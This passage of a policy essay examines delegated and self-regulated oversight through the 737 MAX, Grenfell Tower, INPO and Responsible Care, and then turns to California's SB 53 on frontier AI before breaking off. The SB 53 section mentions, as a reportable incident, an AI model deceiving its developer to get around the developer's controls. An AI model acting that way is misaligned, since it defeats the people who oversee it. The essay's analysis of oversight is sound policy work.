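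Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many of them worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it designates a whole company. An experienced company can then appoint and manage its own representatives. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this role, judging on the FAA's behalf whether designs met the rules while Boeing paid and supervised them. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the FAA's appointees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check was gone.

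To get an aircraft certified, the manufacturer first proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule. The FAA decides which items to check itself and which to delegate. The company's engineers then carry out the tests and analyses, and either FAA staff or the company's representatives decide whether the results show compliance. Finally, the FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate.

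The FAA was supposed to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and review novel or safety-critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, or 32 percent. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work to do.

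### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines' size and position affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

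On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees worried that if they emphasised the MCAS software as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. One of the representatives who acted for the FAA agreed.

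In its early briefings to the FAA, Boeing presented the MCAS software as a modification of the speed trim system that would operate only in limited conditions, and the FAA did not give it detailed attention. Boeing later told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and had called it new.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours after approving the redesign, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the changes because they affected test flights, but that office did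 not tell the other FAA officials.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not react in time. Federal guidance assumed they would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Four of the representatives knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

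Other representatives noticed the faults that later contributed to the crashes. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, and another asked in 2016 whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, but neither concern reached the FAA. Boeing colleagues concluded that repeated activation involved "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.

Boeing's representatives therefore had the inside knowledge that Braithwaite wanted regulators to use. But his 1982 scheme would have made it a crime for a compliance director not to tell the regulator about violations that managers refused to fix, whereas Boeing's representatives had no specific duty to pass on concerns. Even Braithwaite's duty might have failed here, because Boeing thought it was following the rules.

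### Pressure on the representatives and the FAA

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 percent of those who replied perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, also noted signs of undue pressure. It found that too few FAA specialists may have worked on the aircraft, and that some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key technical features. The FAA had very few certification staff who specialised in how people interact with machines, even though the safety of MCAS depended on how pilots would respond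 to it.

FAA staff felt pressure too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that external pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff who received the wider survey answered it, so the results may overrepresent people with complaints. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts:

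- **Rudder cables on the 737 MAX.** FAA specialists thought that debris from an exploding engine could cut the cables that control the rudder. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, advised that the design did not comply with the rules. Managers accepted it.
- **Lightning protection on the 787.** Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wings from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before it had approval. The FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Managers reversed the decision a week later, after Boeing appealed.

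Neither feature caused the two crashes, and managers may sometimes have good reasons to disagree with specialists. An earlier dispute over the 787's lithium batteries is more concerning. According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, but managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who did not require one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container.

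The FAA was also lenient when Boeing broke rules. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, many concerning known problems that Boeing had failed to correct. It settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if Boeing did not improve. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion, so the initial payment was

12 / 80,000 = 0.00015, or 0.015 percent.

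The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had not imposed the additional penalties. In 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the possible $24 million.

In 2015 the FAA had also adopted a policy that favoured counselling and training over fines. Enforcement actions by its aircraft certification office fell by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019. Boeing's failure to keep its promises suggests the fall was not a sign that the gentler methods were working.

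### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification, because manufacturers have expertise that a regulator cannot easily match. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", provided the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It criticized the FAA for not understanding MCAS well enough to judge Boeing's work on it.

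Flying had also become extremely safe under systems that relied on delegation. US airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. This record gives little support to the claim that manufacturers' employees cannot be trusted to certify aircraft.

The record is weaker evidence for the system that the FAA introduced in 2005. Most airliners in service during those years had designs that regulators approved earlier, when designees had closer contact with the FAA. The 787 and the 737 MAX were developed under the new system, and each was grounded within about two years of entering service. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion, but their groundings are more relevant to the new system than the safety of older aircraft is.

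In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned about the new system. They argued that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with strong financial incentives to always judge its own compliance correctly.

### How much did delegation cause?

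Delegation did not create the faults in MCAS. Boeing's engineers chose to rely on a single sensor, and its managers wanted to avoid simulator training. The FAA also let Boeing certify the aircraft as a version of a model first approved in 1967. The rules for such aircraft focused on the parts that had changed and did not require a full analysis of how those parts would interact with the rest of the aircraft.

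Delegation also does not explain why pilots knew so little about MCAS, because the FAA's own staff decided what training pilots would need and agreed to remove MCAS from the manual. They made a poor decision because they did not know about the redesign. An agency that checked everything itself could have made the same mistake if it had relied on the manufacturer for information.

Delegation mattered more in the assessment of the software. The FAA initially planned to review the safety documents on MCAS itself, then delegated the review to Boeing. The international reviewers believed that if FAA technical staff had fully understood the system, they would have examined it as a new use of the stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail that MCAS controlled. This would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. But the FAA might still have missed the danger,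 because its own guidance supported some of Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond.

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. According to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, leading Republicans on the House committee had already stressed that the FAA followed its process, though they thought the FAA and Boeing needed to re-examine the assumptions behind their decisions. The Democratic staff saw the crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system was flawed. These views are compatible, since a process that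 lets a regulator approve software it does not fully understand needs to change even if everyone follows it.

A manufacturer can still influence safety work after a regulator takes that work back. When the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again, it ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests.

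### The prosecution and the 2020 law

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. It alleged that two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for pilot training about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met its terms, which included improving its compliance programme. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, with $500 million for the families of those killed and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

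The penalty only equalled Boeing's estimated savings from avoiding simulator training, so on its own it was too small under the deterrence rule, even if punishment had been certain. The compensation made the total payment much larger, and the grounding cost Boeing billions more. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to make a safe aircraft, but this did not prevent the crashes.

The department charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, who was acquitted in 2022. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to maintain an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December 2024. The department then offered a new agreement without a guilty plea, under which Boeing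 would pay or invest about $1.1 billion. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the case at the department's request, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

Congress had meanwhile addressed several of the problems with delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve companies' new representatives individually, prohibits interference with their work, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also prevents the FAA from delegating certain critical findings until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

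The law did not end the pressure on representatives. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised their management but could still retaliate against them, for example through their pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included pressing a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative had determined that the aircraft did not comply with requirements.

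Delegation has nevertheless continued. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation until mid-2028. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. The FAA and Boeing issue these certificates on alternate weeks, so the FAA can still inspect finished aircraft itself and compare its findings with the company's.

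### Paid certifiers and Grenfell Tower

Boeing's representatives worked for the company they judged. An outside certifier can also depend on the manufacturer if the manufacturer pays its fees.

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in combustible cladding and insulation. *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*, in the magazine *Building*, reports that the public inquiry blamed decades of government failure, poor practice in the construction industry and dishonesty by manufacturers.

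British manufacturers could pay a laboratory to test a product and another body to certify it. The certificates were meant to help builders and officials judge whether a product was suitable. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, they had become "a powerful marketing tool". The British Board of Agrément, the best-known certifier, certified Grenfell Tower's cladding and one of its insulation products, Kingspan K15. Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors, certified K15 and the tower's other insulation product, Celotex RS5000.

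The cladding, Reynobond 55 PE, consisted of aluminium sheets around a plastic core. From January 2008 until after the fire, its manufacturer, Arconic, used a certificate to help sell it in Britain. On Grenfell Tower the panels were folded into trays called cassettes and hung on rails. Arconic had test results showing that the product performed much worse in a fire as cassettes than when riveted flat, but it did not give the results to the certifier, whose certificate did not distinguish between the two forms. In April 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, to support the use of the panels on the tower. Heath reports in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* that contractors and building control officers said they had trusted products because of their certificates.

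Test laboratories could also help a manufacturer mislead its customers. In 2014 Celotex put fire-resistant boards in critical places to help its insulation pass a large fire test at the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatised in 1997. The test report did not mention the boards, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the laboratory had been complicit. Kingspan, another manufacturer, kept using a 2005 test to market its K15 insulation after changing the product's composition.

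The inquiry said the certifiers had a commercial conflict of interest because their need to win and keep customers could make them less rigorous than a body acting in the public interest (quoted in The Construction Index's *Grenfell report recommends nationalising product certification*). A certifier that insisted on seeing every test result might lose a client, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision risked losing Washington Mutual. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service was supposed to check the certifiers, but the inquiry criticised its limited oversight.

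Manufacturers' dishonesty and certifiers' dependence on fees are separate problems. Cuffe reports in *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* that the inquiry called the manufacturers' "systematic dishonesty" a "very significant reason" why Grenfell Tower had such dangerous cladding. A company that hides a bad test can deceive even a certifier with no financial interest. But a certifier that does not need the company's business can more easily demand all the results, commission its own tests and withdraw a certificate when the company does not cooperate.

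### What the government did with warnings

The British government was "well aware" of the risks before the Grenfell fire, according to the inquiry. In 2001, government-commissioned tests showed that cladding with a plastic core like Grenfell's burned violently. The government did not publish the results or tighten its guidance. In 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, killed six people. The coroner asked the government in 2013 to review its building guidance on fire safety, but it had not finished the revision before the Grenfell fire. Officials delayed or disregarded safety matters during those years because ministers were trying to reduce regulation.

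Better certifiers would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Dangerous products could remain on the market because official guidance was unclear or too weak, and the government did not act when it learned of this. Privatisation alone does not explain the Building Research Establishment's performance. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* reports that the inquiry criticised the laboratory's conduct after 1997. But the government also restricted the advice it sought from the laboratory and failed to use some of what it received.

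The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator assess products and issue certificates itself. The government accepted the idea of a single regulator but refused to give it this role. In its *Progress report*, updated in January 2026, the UK Government said that a regulator that tested and certified products would have a new conflict of interest. It plans to strengthen oversight of the existing certifiers instead.

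The government's objection has some merit, because a regulator may be reluctant to admit that a product it certified is dangerous. The FAA had to defend its certificate after the first 737 MAX crash, and it did not ground the aircraft until after the second. But if private bodies do the certifying, they still need to please manufacturers. Oversight can counter that pressure only if the overseer examines enough of the test evidence to notice when a certifier has been too lenient, and is prepared to stop that certifier from issuing certificates.

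## What separates the cases that worked from those that failed?

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but seldom into banks that stayed solvent or aircraft that never crashed. Inquiries can therefore describe what went wrong under a regulator, but they can't show how often the same kind of oversight works.

Disaster inquiries alone cannot show whether lenient regulation raises the risk, because they do not count the regulators under whom nothing happened. Suppose a country has 100 regulators, and inquiries into ten disasters find a lenient regulator behind nine of them. If 90 of the regulators are lenient, the disaster rate is 10 percent for lenient and strict regulators alike, so leniency made no difference. If only 50 are lenient, the rates are 18 percent and 2 percent, and leniency is associated with nine times the risk. The inquiries would read the same in both cases. A real example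 of what inquiries leave out is the years when US airlines flew very safely while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification.

Inquiries are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, it was easy to pick out the one supervisory finding about interest rates. The best protection is evidence from before the outcome, such as the Irish official's note of 2000 or the Boeing engineer's question about a single sensor. Such evidence can still mislead, because nobody has counted the alarming notes about banks that survived or the engineers' worries that came to nothing.

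A committee of the US National Academies had the same difficulty when it advised on safety rules for industries such as offshore oil and pipelines. Its *Summary Assessment* concluded that the effect of rules on catastrophic risk can be hard to discern, and that claims about which type of regulation works are "too often anecdotal". It suggested that regulators track near misses and other early signs of danger. Another approach is to examine arrangements that seem to have worked, and studies that compare firms under self-regulation with similar firms outside it.

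### The nuclear industry's inspections of itself

The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. The companies believed that a serious accident at any one plant would damage them all, hence the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

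INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the inspections work. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other companies' plants, visits each plant. The team watches the control-room crew handle simulator exercises and judges the plant against written objectives that often go beyond the law. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin) and gives the rating privately to the company's chief executive. The next team checks whether the company has fixed the problems.

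If a company does not cooperate, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive, and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO had never done this by 2007, but suspension would make it harder for the company to get insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry owns collectively, can read INPO's reports on its members. NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so a company that lost its cover would have few alternatives.

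INPO has a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects plants itself and can shut them down. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it encourages plants to show them to the NRC and must ensure that the NRC learns of any defect a company is legally required to report. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), INPO also twice chose to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". This arrangement is close to the "benign big gun" of responsive regulation, except that the industry does most of the persuading while the state has the power to punish.

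Performance improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

It is unclear how much of this was due to INPO. INPO produced the figures itself, and there is no comparison group because every operator is a member. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout, and companies had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, since an idle plant earns nothing. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's representative gives the companies' staff "the bulk of the credit".

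The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. About 100 American reactors ran for the 28 years to 2007, or roughly 2,800 reactor-years. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, statisticians can usually rule out only rates above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Here that is

3 / 2,800 ≈ 0.0011 per reactor-year,

or about one meltdown every nine years across 100 reactors. An industry with a risk that high would still have had a one in twenty chance of a clean record.

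There was also a serious near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The system should have prevented this, but neither INPO nor the NRC caught the problem in time. The system did respond well afterwards. INPO called the incident a "defining moment" that showed what can happen when a plant pays too little attention to safety culture. It sent recommendations to every plant, and in 2003 it began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. INPO still has a formal role, and it helped to prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

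### The chemical industry's promise

Chemical companies had a similar reason to police each other. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to adopt.

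The codes contained over 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and nobody outside had to check the assessments. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes.

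King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic releases by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that sector of the industry. Firms that were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members. Members also cleaned up more slowly than other firms, relative to their sectors. The difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at changes within each firm, partly because few firms joined or left during those years.

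They also compared the periods before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members cut their total releases faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year. For members the change was

0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017, or less than 2 percentage points.

King and Lenox suggest that some firms joined for protection. Membership made a poor performer look like everyone else and gave it something to point to after an accident, so it had less reason to improve. Another possibility is that members reported their releases more fully at the start, and the programme may also have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. The study did not cover accidents, which had ruined the industry's reputation. Members did improve, since the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but King and Lenox found no sign that belonging to Responsible Care was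 the reason. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study of the programme, had also identified collective action problems, which arise when each firm can benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others.

The industry later tightened the programme. It told the student-run Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). By about 2005, members also needed external verification of their management systems. King now argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes need pressure from outside the industry and impartial checks. The 2000 study ended before these changes, so it is not evidence about the version with verification.

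### Laws that made factories plan

In the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce them, but let each factory choose its own goals and methods. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 plants and compared changes in those states with changes elsewhere. Releases fell more at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were more likely to cut pollution at its source instead of treating it afterwards. An earlier version of the research estimated the difference from similar plants at nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals, according to *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash). *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* examined nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention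 programmes reduced releases by 11 to 15 percent.

This is better evidence than the Responsible Care study in one respect. State legislatures decided which plants to cover, so a dirty company could not join to improve its image. But states that pass such laws may also be stricter in other ways.

Both studies of state programmes rely on companies' own estimates of their releases, and federal officials checked few of the reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that better monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the reported improvement might therefore not reflect a real fall in pollution.

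Required planning can help because companies overlook savings that take managers' time to find. A company may not bother to search for ways to use less solvent, but once the law makes it search, it will adopt the ideas that save money. This suggests that planning will fail when the necessary changes don't save money. Many of the experts at the workshop behind Coglianese and Nash's article doubted that it could make companies accept large investments or a different business strategy. The bank that had to stop growing and the aircraft maker that had to pay for simulator training both faced changes of this kind.

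Other research at the workshop gave weaker results. A survey of 3,200 factories found that those whose customers had made them adopt environmental management systems reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but no significant gains in other areas. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements came before the programme started. Boston's Charles River became cleaner after the government set a public target, but enforcement played a major part. Coglianese and Nash concluded that such methods are worth using but unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main form of environmental protection.

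### When firms keep their promises

ASIC, the Irish regulator and the FAA all accepted promises from firms that had already broken rules. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when firms keep such promises. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act to test which of those that committed to police themselves improved their compliance.

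Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

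The finding about threats probably doesn't contradict that conclusion. A firm under threat will probably promise whatever ends the matter, whereas a firm that volunteers probably meant to improve anyway. Inspections then make both keep their promises. On this evidence, ASIC's enforceable undertakings were among the least promising uses of self-regulation, because ASIC obtained them from firms it already suspected of breaking the law. The same is true of Boeing's 2015 settlement with the FAA.

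### Seven conditions to check

The failures and the research suggest seven conditions for successful oversight. To be useful, each has to be specific enough for a reader to check against the record:

1. Sanctions that exceed the gain and are used. A large firm that breaks the rules can expect to lose more than it gains, even allowing for the chance of escaping punishment, and there are real cases to support that expectation.
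2. Independent verification. People whom the firm neither pays nor manages examine the product, plant or accounts directly.
3. Provable standards. An outsider could use a written rule and the available evidence to show a breach, without having to prove dishonesty.
4. An independent regulator. Firms cannot cut off its income, leave it for another regulator or get its findings about them softened.
5. A stable political mandate. Ministers and legislators do not press the regulator to go easier on the industry.
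6. Outside scrutiny. Someone other than the firm and its regulator can see how that firm is performing before a disaster happens.
7. Firms' shared stake in each other's conduct. One firm's failure would hurt the others, and they have a way to make it improve.

The table applies these conditions to the conduct that caused the harm in each case, or to the whole programme where there was no single disaster. A question mark means there is too little evidence to give a score.

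| Case | Sanctions | Verification | Provable standards | Independent regulator | Stable mandate | Outside scrutiny | Shared stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | | | | | | | |
| ASIC and the major banks, to 2018 | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| FSA and RBS | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
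| Irish Financial Regulator | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Office of Thrift Supervision and Washington Mutual | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met | ? | Not met | Partly met |
| Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank | Not met | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| FAA and the 737 MAX | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | ? | Not met | Not met |
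| Certifiers and Grenfell Tower | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | ? | Partly met | Met |
| **Apparent successes** | | | | | | | |
| INPO with the NRC | Met | Met | Partly met | ? | ? | Partly met | Met |
| State planning laws | ? | Partly met | Partly met | ? | ? | Met | Not met |

Some of these scores are debatable. Banks have a stake in each other's survival, because a panic can spread, but they had no body like INPO through which to act on it. ASIC scores well on provable standards because charging customers for advice they never received was plainly wrong, although its responsible lending case against Westpac would score worse. The planning laws score only partly on standards because regulators can easily prove that a factory has no plan but would struggle to prove that its plan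 is bad. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer) likewise warns that "good management" is an ambiguous requirement. The scores are also open to hindsight bias, because anyone filling in the table knows how each case ended.

### What the failures have in common

Weak or unused sanctions are the only condition that every failure shares. Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank are the most informative cases because examiners had found many of the problems at both banks, but verification did little good when nobody forced the banks to act on the findings.

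This pattern partly reflects how the cases were selected. If a regulator punishes a firm early and the firm reforms, there is usually no disaster and no inquiry to study. There may also be many regulators that rarely punish anyone and whose firms behave well. The comparison studies are a better test because they include firms that did well. Responsible Care lacked sanctions and produced no measurable benefit, but it also lacked verification and clear standards, so we can't tell from the study which of these mattered most. Short and Toffel provide more direct evidence for close surveillance than for harsh penalties. It is reasonable to put sanctions and verification first, but the evidence doesn't justify ranking one above the other.

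The two apparent successes worked differently. INPO depends on a shared stake and keeps its findings confidential, while the planning laws applied to factories that had no particular stake in each other and whose releases anyone could look up. But in both cases, firms could not easily opt out, and outsiders had some information about how individual plants were doing. The successes also had more modest aims or more helpful incentives than the failures. The planning laws mostly asked factories to look for improvements, and nuclear companies made more money when their plants ran reliably. Two cases are too few to show that any shared feature is essential, and the evidence for one of them comes largely from INPO's description of itself.

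### How the list should change

A provable standard also has to be strict enough to prevent the harm. Bear Stearns met its capital rules, and Boeing's staff thought that MCAS met the safety rules. A regulator could have enforced those rules perfectly without preventing either disaster. Provability matters most where punishment depends on a court. INPO can manage with broad objectives because it relies on chief executives, an insurer and the NRC rather than a court.

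Verifiers need access to what the firm already knows. Arconic's certifier and the FAA both lacked worrying test results that the companies had. An independent inspector who sees only what the company chooses to submit can't easily notice such omissions.

Independence is of little use to a regulator without enough capable staff. The teams overseeing RBS and Boeing were very small for the job. INPO sends up to 20 people to a single plant, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry. Such loans would normally raise concerns about capture, since these staff will return to the companies they inspect. This may be less of a problem at INPO because those companies would also suffer if a plant had an accident after a lenient inspection. The NRC can also check the same plants independently.

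Outside scrutiny seems to depend on some informed outsider being able to see the results and act on them. For nuclear plants, these outsiders include the insurer as well as the regulator. The results need not always be published. INPO argues for confidentiality, and its inspectors may hear more because of it. King and Lenox also suggest independent certifiers, the press and campaign groups as outsiders, but Grenfell showed that a certifier is a doubtful choice if the firm pays its fees.

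A shared stake should be seen as helpful, but not as a substitute for the other conditions. The chemical industry had one, and it was not enough. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition between them, so they could watch each other more easily and were less tempted to cheat. Where firms compete, one company's disaster may also bring its rivals new customers.

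The case for a stable political mandate is the least certain. Well-documented pressure from politicians for lighter regulation preceded the failures at RBS, in Ireland and at Grenfell Tower. But none of the comparison studies tested the effect of that pressure, and ASIC kept bringing large cases after the government told it in 2021 to support economic growth. A regulator's mandate is worth examining for early signs of trouble, but what the regulator then does deserves more weight.

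## How much do current AI laws leave to the developers?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on how developers of the most capable AI models must manage severe risks. Under all four, developers write their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit those risks. They don't need a regulator's approval before relying on a framework. The laws differ more in who can check a developer's claims and how heavily the authorities can punish a breach.

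### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are covered companies with revenue above US$500 million in the previous year.

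A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework is meant to manage "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than US$1 billion of damage. But the act does not specify how low that risk must be. A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

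With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers can therefore leave many near misses unreported, although the National Academies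 committee wanted regulators to track near misses as one of the early signs of danger.

SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or its models. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed US$1 million per violation.

The act relies partly on employees to reveal problems. A developer must not retaliate against risk staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to respond. Like Boeing's representatives, these employees may report a problem but have no duty to do so. The protection also doesn't cover reports to independent safety evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators. The company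 said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

### New York and Illinois

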